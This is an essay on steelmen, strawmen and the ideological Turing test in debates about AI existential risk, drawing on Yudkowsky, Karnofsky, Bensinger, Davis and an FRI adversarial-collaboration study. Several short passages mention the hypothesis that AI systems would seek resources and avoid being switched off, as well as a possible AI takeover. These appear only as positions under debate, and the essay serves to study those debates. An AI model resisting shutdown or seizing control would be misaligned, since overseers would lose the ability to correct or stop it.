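# Steelmen of AI risk positions that their own holders reject: how to judge a restatement

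## What a steelman is and why its target may object

A steelman is a restatement of another person's position in what the writer takes to be its strongest form, whether or not that person ever put it that way. The word plays on *strawman*, a version weaker than the position its defenders hold. Steelmanning is common in arguments about AI risk, especially existential risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover. People on each side restate the other side's case before answering it, often with some care, but the holders of the position often reply that the restatement is not what they believe.

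Eliezer Yudkowsky has made that reply about steelmanning in general. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will, by default, kill everyone. Lex Fridman interviewed him in March 2023 for episode 368 of Fridman's podcast, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. While they were discussing whether OpenAI should open-source GPT-4, then its newest model, Yudkowsky said that anyone trying to understand him should describe his position as he would describe it, and should not improve it. Fridman thought of steelmanning as the most charitable interpretation of what a person says, but Yudkowsky didn't want that either. He wanted people to understand what he was actually saying.

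Yudkowsky did accept one practice that Fridman counted as steelmanning. If his words could mean either something foolish and out of keeping with everything else he has said, or something a reasonable person with his other beliefs might say, he thought the listener should choose the second reading. Fridman then offered to steelman *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across the board) will be fatal. Fridman planned to pick out the most powerful points and present them well. Yudkowsky asked whether Fridman would believe what he was presenting.

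Yudkowsky and Fridman were using one word for several operations. A person restating a view can settle what an ambiguous sentence means, choose among the holder's own arguments, put them in better words, replace a premise with a better one, or swap the conclusion for one that is easier to defend. Yudkowsky accepts settling ambiguity and objects to replacing. Fridman's offer was mostly choosing and rewording, which lies in between. These operations are hard to tell apart in practice, because which reading seems sensible to a listener depends on what the listener already believes. Someone can sincerely think he is clearing up an ambiguity while he is replacing a premise. Yudkowsky's criterion is whether a reading fits the speaker's other statements. This gives some protection, because a listener can check the fit without finding the reading plausible himself.

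*AGI Ruin* shows how an attempt to improve an argument can go wrong. Yudkowsky writes there that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) is lethally difficult. A sympathetic reader who finds this extravagant might tone it down to something easier to defend, like "nobody can prove that these systems are safe, and we shouldn't build what we can't prove safe." Yudkowsky rules this out in the same passage, saying that he isn't talking about provable alignment or perfect goals. He would settle for a powerful AGI that completed one decisive engineering task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, and he claims that current techniques are not on course to deliver even that. The toned-down version replaces this claim with a demand for proof that he doesn't make.

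### Strawmen, charity, Dennett's rule and the ideological Turing test

People complained about strawmen before the term existed. Isaac Watts, in his *Logick* (1724), described disputants who misstate an adversary's opinion and "ascribe sentiments to him which he doth not acknowledge." The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), distinguished this from a subtler form, in which the critic refutes a weak version or a poor defender of a position and treats this as refuting the whole position. Aikin and John Casey later called the subtler form the weak man, and added the hollow man, a position that nobody the critic has met holds ("some people say..."). The weak man matters a good deal for AI risk because a critic can create one using only accurate quotations, for example by quoting the most excitable person on a forum.

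People can also create strawmen in good faith. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), which revisits Yudkowsky's list, a commenter who writes as the post's author agreed that one section was "arguing against a strawman" and promised to remove it. The commenter still thought the original argument was weak but was finding it hard to say why. Strawmen probably often arise this way, when a critic senses a flaw, can't locate it, and refutes a similar argument instead.

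The principle of charity is the rule of reading other people as reasonable. In philosophy it is associated with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can interpret a stranger's language without assuming that most of what the stranger says is sensible. The rule is vaguer in everyday argument. Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), points out that people use "charity" to mean finding someone's true view, improving it, or a mixture of the two. He thinks this is worse than open steelmanning, because a person who announces a steelman has at least told everyone what they are doing. *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen* uses "mithrilman," after Tolkien's fictional metal, for an argument that the listener treats as much stronger than it is and accepts without understanding the reasons for it.

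Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also notes that people can use a demand for charity to dismiss any argument with an absurd-sounding conclusion, by claiming that the arguer must have read someone uncharitably. Similarly, "everyone will die" sounds absurd to many people, so a charitable reader assumes that the speaker means something milder. That is sometimes correct, but Yudkowsky means it literally, so in his case charity makes the restatement less accurate.

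Daniel Dennett gave a stricter rule in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), and credited it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before criticising a position, a critic should re-express it so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target thanks the critic and wishes she had thought of putting it that way. The critic then lists the points on which they agree and anything learned from her, and only then starts the rebuttal. The rule lets the critic improve only the wording of her position, and she decides whether the new wording is better. If the critic adds a premise she doesn't hold, she may find it interesting, but she has no reason to thank the critic for stating her view.

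The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test (ITT) on the blog EconLog in June 2011, after Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, *Ideological Turing test*, defines it as a test of whether a person can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do. The test is modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a human's. In the ITT, the judges hold the view and the impostor rejects it. People have since run the test with readers who didn't know who had written the answers. Bensinger cares only about the ability to describe someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not about matching their jargon or speech patterns.

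A steelman and an ITT entry can differ sharply even when the same careful person writes both. If the holders of a view rely heavily on a bad argument, a steelman will leave it out, but a good ITT entry will include it, because omitting it would reveal that the writer doesn't hold the view.

### Why people object to a steelman of their own view

The most common complaint is that the steelman is inaccurate. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views (quoted by Bensinger). When he criticises others, he wrote, he tries to understand accurately which premises matter most to their most important decisions, and to address those. This is demanding, but it gives a critic a definite thing to look for, which "the strongest version" doesn't.

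The target may also object that the reasons for a belief affect what follows from it. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on Ozy Brennan's *Against Steelmanning* (2016). He suggests that someone who rejects an argument for X but accepts X on other grounds should say so, ask whether that is enough to move on, and be prepared to hear that the exact argument matters for a later conclusion. For example, suppose two people agree that governments should restrict the most capable AI systems, but one fears that criminals will misuse them and the other fears that the systems will escape human control. Restricting access to a few trusted companies might satisfy the first person but do almost nothing to address the second person's fear. A critic who "strengthens" the second person's argument by substituting misuse keeps the conclusion but leaves out the reason that person would find such a restriction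 inadequate.

Bensinger himself worries that steelmanning gets in the way of correcting mistakes. If a charitable listener replaces someone's wrong belief with a better one, neither of them is likely to notice the mistake. He says that what a person believes is a factual question, and he compares steelmanning it to sharing out points so that every player gets a fair number. But he thinks steelmen help people come up with new arguments, provided that the person restating the view admits to changing the subject.

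Holders may also find a steelman insulting. One commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) put the implied message as "I can state your views better than you can." Yudkowsky regards steelmanning as what you do when you have met an idea only in a garbled media version and can't tell whether a smart person would defend it, so doing it to someone's face suggests that you think they are about as reliable as the media. He has also claimed that a steelman is usually weaker than the real argument. This is plausible when an outsider has spent an afternoon on a subject that the holder has worked on for years, but doubtful as a general rule, since holders aren't always the best advocates of their own positions. Still, what a restater calls the strongest version is often just the one he would find easiest to agree with, and holders can usually tell. These objections don't settle whether steelmanning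 is good practice, and *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) defends it against Bensinger.

### The camps on AI risk

The AI risk debate has more than two sides that someone might restate. Some people, such as Yudkowsky, think that AI much more capable than people will kill everyone unless researchers solve problems that they are not on course to solve. Others see a serious but manageable risk. An alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5% rejected Yudkowsky's arguments in detail in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), partly because the researcher thinks that the process by which humans acquire values is not that complex and might guide a similar one in AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet, with effects that spread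 over decades as organisations adapt. They stress that "normal" doesn't mean minor, which critics of the phrase tend to miss. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are prominent in a group that puts present harms first, such as biased systems, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Others want to develop AI faster, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down causes deaths that it could have prevented.

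Here, *concerned* people are those who think that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of existential catastrophe, and *sceptics* are those who think that the risk is very small or the argument for it unsound. These labels don't match the camps exactly. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 5% takes the sceptical side against Yudkowsky, though a risk that high would horrify people in most fields. Someone who puts present harms first may think that the catastrophe argument is nonsense, or that it has some merit but other work is more urgent. Outsiders tend to overlook these differences. *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's write-up of a discussion with Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, mentions the view that talk of catastrophe is merely a "distraction" from near-term harms. Some people do say this, but using it to summarise the present-harms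 camp would itself be an outsider's restatement.

### Three standards

"Is this a fair account of their view?" can mean at least three things:

- **Endorsement:** the restatement succeeds if the holders accept it as their view. Dennett's rule and the ITT both belong here, though they collect the holders' verdict differently.
- **Strength:** the restatement succeeds if it gives the best available argument. This is the natural standard for a steelman.
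- **Typicality:** the restatement succeeds if it matches what most people on that side believe. A weak man fails by this standard even when every quotation is accurate.

Endorsement and typicality are nearly the same for a small group with one settled doctrine. They differ when the person restated is unusual for his side, as the most prominent writers often are. They can also differ within a large group, because people will agree to a flattering summary of their view that they would not have given in answer to an open question.

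Here is an invented example in which all three come apart. Nora says:

> Advanced AI will probably kill us all, because nobody can look inside a system like that and check what it wants.

Suppose also that most people who share her fear give a different reason for it, namely terrorists and hostile governments. Three people restate her view.

Ana writes, "Nobody can check what an advanced AI wants, so we should assume that it will want something fatal to us, and we'll probably die." Nora says this is exactly her view, so Ana's restatement meets the endorsement standard, but it fails the other two. The argument is poor, because being unable to check a system's goals is not evidence of what they are. It also isn't typical, because most people who share Nora's fear are thinking about terrorists.

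Cal writes, "Terrorists or a hostile government will use advanced AI to kill us all." Most people on Nora's side believe this, so Cal's restatement meets the typicality standard. Nora rejects it because she thinks AI would kill us even if careful people used it. It also isn't the best argument available, because Cal gives no reason to think that attackers could kill everyone, or would want to, since they would die too.

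Ben writes, "Companies are racing to release systems whose goals nobody can check, and a mistake with a capable enough system might be impossible to undo. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that is reason enough to stop until somebody can check." This avoids the weakness in Nora's reasoning, which depended on guessing the system's goals. But even if it is the best argument anyone has, it isn't what most people on her side believe, and Nora won't accept it as hers. Ben replaced her "probably" with a one-in-twenty chance and her prediction with a policy recommendation. For all he knows, she thinks it is too late for a policy to help.

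## Choosing a standard by what the restatement is for

Which of Ana, Ben and Cal did the best job depends on why somebody wanted an account of Nora's view. Suppose a legislator has to vote on a bill to halt the training of the largest AI models. Learning that Nora's reasoning about unknown goals is poor doesn't help much with the vote, because somebody else may have a better reason for a halt. Ben's restatement gives one, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that Nora rejects it.

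Suppose a campaign group wants Nora to sign an open letter supporting the bill. If the letter gives Ben's one-in-twenty chance of disaster, she may refuse, because she thinks disaster is probable and doesn't want her name beside a lower figure. The group needs Ana's restatement. A journalist writing about what people on Nora's side fear needs Cal's, even though its argument is thin, and should add how many people on that side give other reasons.

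So a restater should first decide what the restatement is for. The strength standard suits finding out whether a conclusion is true, the endorsement standard suits understanding or bargaining with a particular person, and the typicality standard suits describing a group.

### Why the purpose decides the standard

A conclusion can be true even if everyone who believes it argues for it badly. A sceptic who refutes every argument he has heard for AI catastrophe still doesn't know whether a better one exists. He can try to find or build one, and if the best version he comes up with also fails, he has some reason to lower his confidence in the conclusion, depending on how hard he looked. He can get arguments from people who hold the conclusion, but he doesn't need them to approve his version.

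When the aim is to understand or bargain with someone, her actual premises matter, because they determine what she will do next. For example, suppose a developer who releases AI models for anyone to download opposes a law that would require a licence for large ones. A campaigner for the law decides that the developer's best argument is that most models aren't dangerous, and offers to exempt every model that passes a safety test. The developer likes this even less. She opposes licences because she expects big companies to shape the rules to keep small competitors out, and a safety test would give them another rule to shape. The campaigner's argument may be better than the developer's own, but it doesn't help in bargaining with her.

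Describing a group's beliefs requires counting how many members hold them. When a writer says that "the doomers believe" something, readers take this as a claim about many people, so a brilliant argument or a famous spokesman can't make it true. A politician who wants to know whether a compromise will satisfy the concerned public needs to know which reasons are common, including the bad ones.

Many pieces of writing have more than one purpose. An essay arguing that "the AI doom argument" fails, for example, is usually meant both to settle whether catastrophe is likely and to tell readers what the other camp thinks. One restatement will rarely serve both purposes, so it is safer to write two and say which is the camp's view and which is the writer's improvement on it.

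### The dispute from Kaas to Davis

People recommended steelmanning before it had that name. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who according to the *Steven Kaas* page on the rationality forum LessWrong wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, said that if you want to be on the right side of disputes, you will refute your opponents' arguments, but if you want to produce truth, you will fix their arguments for them. He added that you must fight not only the creature in front of you but also "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse." His advice is for someone testing their own beliefs, and he doesn't suggest telling opponents that the strengthened argument is what they think.

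Brendan Mooney, in a comment on *In favor of steelmanning*, recalls the example of a Marxist and a liberal from Ozy Brennan's *Against Steelmanning* (2016). Mooney warns that someone who puts another person's argument in the form that seems strongest to himself can miss what the other person is saying, including the most important insights behind it. This can easily happen between people with very different assumptions, because what looks like a flaw to one may be the other's central premise. In the AI risk debate, a sceptic might hear that a system could pursue goals nobody gave it, dismiss this as science fiction, and repair the argument by making it about companies that ship unreliable software. The result is a decent case for product liability law, but it leaves out the claim that frightened the other person.

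In his comment on Brennan's essay, Yudkowsky says to use the ITT for communication and to reserve steelmanning for ideas that the listener has met only in a garbled version. His one exception is that a listener may say, in effect, "on my assumptions, the plausible thing that sounds most like this is...", because this tells the speaker what the listener assumes.

The best-known complaint from someone whose views had been restated came the following year, in Karnofsky's *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017). Explaining how he handled public argument as the head of Open Philanthropy, he listed steelmanning with strawmanning and nitpicking as things he tries to avoid. He mentions only in passing that steelmen rarely resemble his views, and his main concern was the premises behind people's important decisions. He also writes that he often sees people who are quite confident about his reasoning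 but have an extremely inaccurate picture of it. A better argument for Open Philanthropy's current grants is irrelevant to a critic who wants it to act differently if that argument had no influence on the grants.

*ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* quotes a private Facebook thread from the same year, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he and Karnofsky were both on record against steelmanning people. He advised trying to pass someone's ITT if you think there is any chance they have a good argument, and said it is false to pretend they have one if they don't. For people who want to search for better arguments themselves because such arguments might exist, his advice was "don't drag the other person into it." This is compatible with Kaas's exercise, because Yudkowsky is objecting to attributing the result to someone else.

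In the 2022 post that collects these remarks, Bensinger proposes that people in a discussion should mostly learn about the subject, try to pass each other's ITTs, and look for cruxes (questions whose answers would change somebody's mind). He regards steelmanning as a niche skill. He also suggests exercises for separating accuracy from generosity, such as writing a steelman that explicitly denies the original claim. For example, somebody could answer "AI will kill us because it will hate us" with a better argument that begins by denying that AI will hate anyone, so that nobody could mistake it for the original speaker's view.

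JP Addison wrote *In favor of steelmanning* in May 2023 after hearing second-hand about Yudkowsky's remarks to Fridman. He thinks the restater should decide which version of a view is strongest, since the restater is the one trying to learn something. In his example, a friend notices that he is sad and tells him to get a dog. He isn't fond of dogs, so the friend's praise of their joyfulness doesn't persuade him. But the friend also mentions that a dog lying nearby makes the house feel less empty, which gives him the idea of getting a cat. If he had tried to pass the friend's ITT, he would have concentrated on the joy of dogs and learned nothing useful.

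Addison calls a steelman "fanfiction of your idea," and asks people to say when they are writing it. During a conversation he recommends an attitude closer to the ITT. Afterwards, in private notes or with somebody else, he thinks people can do what they like with the idea. This concedes much of what the objectors wanted. The friend who recommended a dog would not recognise "get a cat" as her view, and Addison doesn't claim that she would. His approach fits well with Smith's suggestion in *Benny Smith's Shortform* to present a steelman as the argument you agree with most and drop the word "strongest."

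In January 2024, Zack M. Davis argued in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* that Bensinger had things backwards. An ITT measures how well you can model someone else's model of the world, and Davis usually cares more about the world itself. When somebody makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to repair it and see whether the repaired version exposes a weakness, since he learns nothing by only rebutting the original. He compares this to accepting a colleague's suggested code change after modifying it, which programmers do so often that they have no special name for it.

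In a later review of his own post, Davis described a reversal. In 2008 Kaas had said that people who care about truth fix their opponents' arguments, and by 2017 Yudkowsky was saying that steelmanning people is bad because, as Davis puts it, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had said so. That description isn't quite fair, since Yudkowsky gave reasons in the same short message, and Davis's post had answered one of them. The two pieces of advice also conflict less than Davis suggests, because Kaas was talking about arguments and Yudkowsky about people. They conflict more directly over Yudkowsky's claim that steelmen usually turn out weaker than the original arguments. If that is true, someone who follows Kaas's advice will often end up answering a weaker argument than the one he started with.

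### Does steelmanning hide what people believe?

A holder's rejection of a steelman matters when someone attributes the new argument to that holder. A commenter on Davis's post who sees merit in both practices notes that steelmanning often helps to mislead people about what a person or group believes, and that people can spend a lot of time on positions nobody holds. The obvious remedy for misattribution is to label the steelman. One contributor to *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* describes steelmanning as something people do for themselves, building the strongest case against their own position to see whether it holds up. On this account, the argument belongs to the person who built it, and that person shouldn't attribute it to anyone else, even rhetorically.

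Labelling a restatement a steelman doesn't reliably prevent misattribution. "Here is a steelman of the sceptics" still mentions the sceptics, and a reader who summarises the piece a week later will probably write "sceptics argue that..." Some people also think that a restatement counts as a steelman only if the holder accepts it, so the word can suggest an endorsement that the holder never gave. It is clearer to write "Nora argues from our ignorance of the system's goals. I think the following argument is better, and it isn't hers."

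A label also doesn't improve the restater's own understanding. Someone who habitually translates other people's arguments into terms he finds sensible may come to think that everybody nearly agrees with him. This is especially likely when the disagreement is about values. Suppose someone cares mainly about whether humanity survives the next thousand years and wants to state the best case for developing AI quickly. He looks for ways in which speed improves the odds of survival, finds only weak ones, and concludes that the people who want speed have a weak case. But they may care mostly about patients who will die of diseases that AI might help to cure, in which case he has missed their argument by trying to strengthen it using his own values.

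But refusing to offer any version except the speaker's own can also hide what people believe. Suppose a concerned person says that a model "wants" to avoid being switched off, and a sceptic spends an hour denying that software can want anything. If the sceptic had asked, "Do you mean that it acts in ways that keep it running?", she might have said yes at once, and they could have discussed whether models do that. If he had guessed wrong, she would have corrected him. Yudkowsky's exception covers this case because the sceptic presents his guess as a guess and she is there to answer, which she would not be if he made the same guess in an essay about her.

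### Does asking for an ITT first block useful criticism?

Davis says he doesn't expect people to pass his ITT before they criticise his ideas, because requiring it would make it harder for them to tell him about flaws. He is right about many criticisms. If a forecast of AI progress contains an arithmetic mistake, a reader can point it out without knowing why the forecaster is worried. Larger criticisms require more understanding. To say that the mistake makes the forecaster's conclusion fail, a critic has to know that the conclusion depended on the mistaken figure, and forecasters often have other grounds for their conclusions.

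A strict requirement would also affect which critics get heard. The literature on AI risk is long, and the people who read enough of it to imitate its authors are disproportionately those who found the first few arguments convincing. An economist with a good objection about how slowly firms adopt new technology may never read that much. If concerned people listened only to critics who could pass for one of them, they would miss objections like this one and come to believe that few informed critics exist.

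*Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* gives some evidence that the loss is small. Karnofsky and his colleagues had worked hard to publish their reasoning for almost a decade, yet he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised a new consideration and changed their views. Their valuable criticism came from a few well-informed people who followed the work closely. But an organisation that is bad at learning from outsiders would report the same experience. Karnofsky acknowledges that the failure may partly be his own, and that he came to value public argument less partly because he became an insider.

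Karnofsky's routine is much less demanding than an Ideological Turing Test. Before publishing, he shows the text to a sample of the people whose views it addresses, unless they are outright adversaries. He almost always learns something that improves it. He doesn't give them editorial control, and he won't print a sentence he thinks is untrue or write in someone else's voice. He finds that this makes criticism easier, so he is willing to do more of it. Unknown critics can't count on a reply from a famous target, but they can send the draft, wait a reasonable time and publish anyway, as Karnofsky does when nobody answers. So checking with the holder needn't block criticism, provided that the holder doesn't get a veto.

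Davis does use the ITT when someone keeps strawmanning him, by asking that person to repeat his view in their own words. He also calls it a crucial remedy for people who believe they are steelmanning but produce arguments worse than the originals. But he regards having to use it as a sign that something has gone wrong, and advises people who need it regularly to find better interlocutors. People who steelman badly don't know they are doing it. In a conversation the other person can protest, but much of the argument about AI risk takes place in essays about people who are absent. There the correction will probably come after publication, when the holder reads the piece and writes an angry reply. Addison's rule of thumb has a similar gap, since a published essay is neither a live conversation nor a private document.

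Davis's other defence of ignoring the ITT depends on how much the critic already knows. He couldn't pass an ITT for Islam or extrasensory perception. He counts this as a real gap in his understanding, but he has limited time and strong reasons to doubt that minds are a basic ingredient of reality. Some sceptics treat AI catastrophe the same way, which is reasonable if they have equally strong reasons that don't depend on what the concerned people say. Whether they have such reasons is a large part of the dispute. A sceptic who relies on a general rule, such as "predictions of doom have always been wrong," should at least find out why the other side thinks this case is different.

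### Positions and people

Another commenter on Davis's post suggests that steelmanning is best for positions, while ITT-passing is most natural when you are trying to coordinate with or persuade someone in particular. To find out whether X is true, you look for the strongest arguments for and against it. To negotiate with a political bloc, you find out what its members want and how they think about the problem. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Bensinger are complaining about people who act as if they are in a dialogue with them but keep answering something else. The commenter believes them, but still thinks it is a mistake to call the search for strong arguments bad. A commenter on Addison's post drew a similar distinction from experience, finding steelmanning natural in arguments about public policy but an odd fit for describing the commenter's own views.

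This distinction resolves much of the dispute, and it is close to the matching of purposes to standards above. It leaves open which practice is normal and which is niche. That depends on how often people argue to learn about the world and how often they argue to deal with each other, and the commenter who drew the distinction didn't know. The answer matters little to a writer, who only needs to know what the current restatement is for.

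The distinction handles some cases badly. A critic who discusses "Yudkowsky's argument" or the thesis that AI is a normal technology is discussing both a position and its authors. An improved version that contradicts their texts is a different position, which the critic can still examine, but under another name. Groups are also difficult, because a group is neither one position nor one person. A critic who steelmans "the accelerationist position" has usually assumed that accelerationists share a single position.

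The distinction may also mislead someone who cares only about the truth into thinking he can ignore the people who hold the position. They have often spent years on the question and may well already have the strongest argument, which he has to understand before he can tell whether his repair is an improvement. Addison accepts that ITTs can lead to better steelmen, but admits that he often stops at a steelman because ITTs are harder. One of his readers asked why anyone should steelman a weak argument for his own benefit when he could look up a stronger version. On AI risk, it usually makes sense to read the best defenders before trying to repair an argument, because both sides have published a great deal.

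Mooney doubts that people choose between the two practices. He has spent a lot of time trying to be charitable and teaching undergraduates to do the same, and says he has basically never picked one deliberately during a conversation. He thinks of charity as a sense of balance, like a skateboarder's, between what the other person is thinking and related thoughts that could support her position. If he committed to one practice in advance, he would sometimes miss the insight he was looking for. This seems true of conversation, but a writer has time to choose before drafting and doesn't have the other person's reactions as a guide.

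### The objectors' own stake in the AI risk debate

Yudkowsky, Bensinger, and Karnofsky, three of the main objectors, are figures in the AI risk debate, and Karnofsky's foundation funded work on AI risk. Each had an interest in the rule he proposed. If a critic must satisfy the holder before his criticism counts, the holder can dismiss any criticism by never being satisfied, and this is easier to do with an intricate argument than a simple one. Their experience is also unusual, because they had written at length about their views and had met many people who knew less about the subject. Someone with half-formed intuitions might welcome a better version from a listener, and might adopt it.

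None of this refutes the holders' reasons, and each holder is the best judge of whether a steelman resembles what they think, as Karnofsky is for steelmen of his views. But holders have no such authority on whether the steelman is a better argument than their own, and their stake in the answer makes their judgment less reliable. So there is little reason to doubt Yudkowsky when he reports that people improve his view into something he doesn't believe, but his claim that the improved versions are usually weaker needs to be checked case by case by someone with less at stake.

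People outside the AI risk debate make the same complaint. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018), which shares only its title with Brennan's essay, calls the practice impractical and unethical in argument and criticism. It draws much the same line as Yudkowsky between settling an ambiguity and editing what someone said. But the objectors within the AI risk debate are more relevant to anyone who writes about it, because listeners are so often tempted to tone down their conclusions. This probably happens less to people whose conclusions sound ordinary, so they may have less reason to complain.

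It is much harder to say how often this happens, because people write posts when they are misrepresented but hardly ever when a stranger describes their view correctly. Karnofsky's "rarely" is his own impression, and he gave no count.

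## Asking the holders whether they accept the restatement

Under the endorsement standard the holder is the judge, so the obvious thing to do is to ask her. Karnofsky's habit of showing people a draft before he publishes is a light version of this. A fuller version goes like this:

1. Name the person whose view it is, and the date. Yudkowsky can object to a summary of what he wrote in 2022, but nobody in particular can object to a summary of "the doomers."
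2. Write the restatement on its own, without a rebuttal. A holder who gets both will spend the whole reply on the rebuttal.
3. Send it to the holder and ask what is wrong with it. "Is this fair?" invites a polite yes.
4. Keep the corrections in the holder's own words, including any that seem mistaken.
5. Revise it and send it again. Stop when the holder has nothing left to correct, or when the only corrections left are ones you aren't willing to make.
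6. Publish the restatement together with whatever the holder still disputes.

Suppose Ben sends Nora his paragraph about the one-in-twenty chance. She replies that she thinks disaster is probable and that she never said anybody should stop. Ben changes the number and removes the call to stop, which leaves him with roughly what Ana wrote. He thinks that argument is poor, but he can publish it as Nora's view and put his own argument in a separate paragraph under his own name. If Nora also wants him to write that her argument is conclusive, he can refuse and report that she considers it conclusive.

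When the holder doesn't reply, the restater can say so and rely on quotations. When the view belongs to a group, the restater should ask several members, preferably ones who disagree with each other. Two camps can also write a restatement they both accept. The joint text from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and *AI as Normal Technology* is an example.

### An eight-week test with 22 people

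The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tried something like this in April and May 2023. A year earlier it had run a tournament in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in prediction contests) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered them before.

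The follow-up, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which people who disagree have to show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. For the concerned group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

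For eight weeks the participants made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each of them also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics also had a reading list, which included Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The researchers describe no equivalent reading or sessions on the sceptical case for the concerned group. So the study was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds after hearing the case for concern than of the reverse.

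To check understanding, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the best three arguments put forward by each side. They sorted the answers under headings and compared each side's own arguments with the other side's version of them. One of the concerned group's arguments was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and not being switched off. This is how the two accounts of the concerned case line up:

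| Concerned participants' own arguments | Sceptics' summary of them |
|---|---|
| Avoiding extinction needs many things to go right, and many of them seem unlikely | No entry |
| Base rates are hard to use for a transformative technology | Base rates are hard to use for unprecedented situations |
| Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been very fast, often faster than people predicted |
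| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Alignment is hard and nobody knows how to do it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make labs incautious | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| No entry | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky |
| Named much less often | We should be very cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely |

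Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each side had a good model of the other, and most of the rows match closely. But the mismatches all make the concerned position milder. A commenter on FRI's own summary of the study noticed that the concerned group's first argument, an important one, was missing from the sceptics' version. Teshi (an alias), a concerned participant, explained that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and get a low number, while concerned people do the same for the steps that lead to survival and get a low number for survival.

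The sceptics replaced this argument with a precautionary one, that we should prepare for the worst even if it probably won't happen. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can accept that, but someone who puts it at 25% has little need for it because they don't consider the worst a remote possibility. Ben changed Nora's view in the same way.

This doesn't prove that the sceptics had misunderstood. The researchers asked for the *best* arguments, and a sceptic might know the argument about survival but leave it out because he thinks it is bad. At least one sceptic, Blake, had heard it from Wesley, a concerned participant, who told him on a call that very few of the ways things could go leave humans alive. Asking which argument matters most to the other side would have been a cleaner test of endorsement.

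The concerned group's summary of the sceptics also left out two headings from the sceptics' own list: that there isn't enough evidence to be confident that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. It did include that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, that the arguments for risk are mostly theoretical, and that people may be well placed to stop dangerous systems. Individual answers came closer to the sceptics' list than the summary did. Quentin, for example, thought the sceptics' most interesting point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy.

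A larger problem is that the researchers, not the holders, judged whether the summaries matched. Rosenberg and colleagues say that they never directly asked participants during the project whether the other group understood them, though they did ask for opinions of the other group in general. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not. Some participants added that the other side was misunderstanding their arguments. The researchers could easily have shown each concerned participant what the sceptics wrote and asked what was wrong with it. They could also have run a blind test by mixing the summaries with genuine answers and seeing whether holders could pick them out. The researchers call their evidence that the two sides understood each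 other "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" is the safer description because nobody put the summaries to the holders.

The researchers' account of the two groups is also a restatement. They showed participants the results and took suggestions on how to interpret them, which is more than most writers do. But they describe the concerned group as more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and Wesley had written in the final survey that the basic case "just isn't that hard to understand, convoluted or disjunctive." In Wesley's version, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. The two sides disagree partly about whether that counts as a long argument.

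### The forecasts hardly moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even in the concerned group, the discussions with the sceptics may have changed only one or two people's forecasts. Six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six credited the response of governments and the public to AI, because GPT-4 had just come out and politicians were starting to pay attention. One cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it,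 and one gave no reason.

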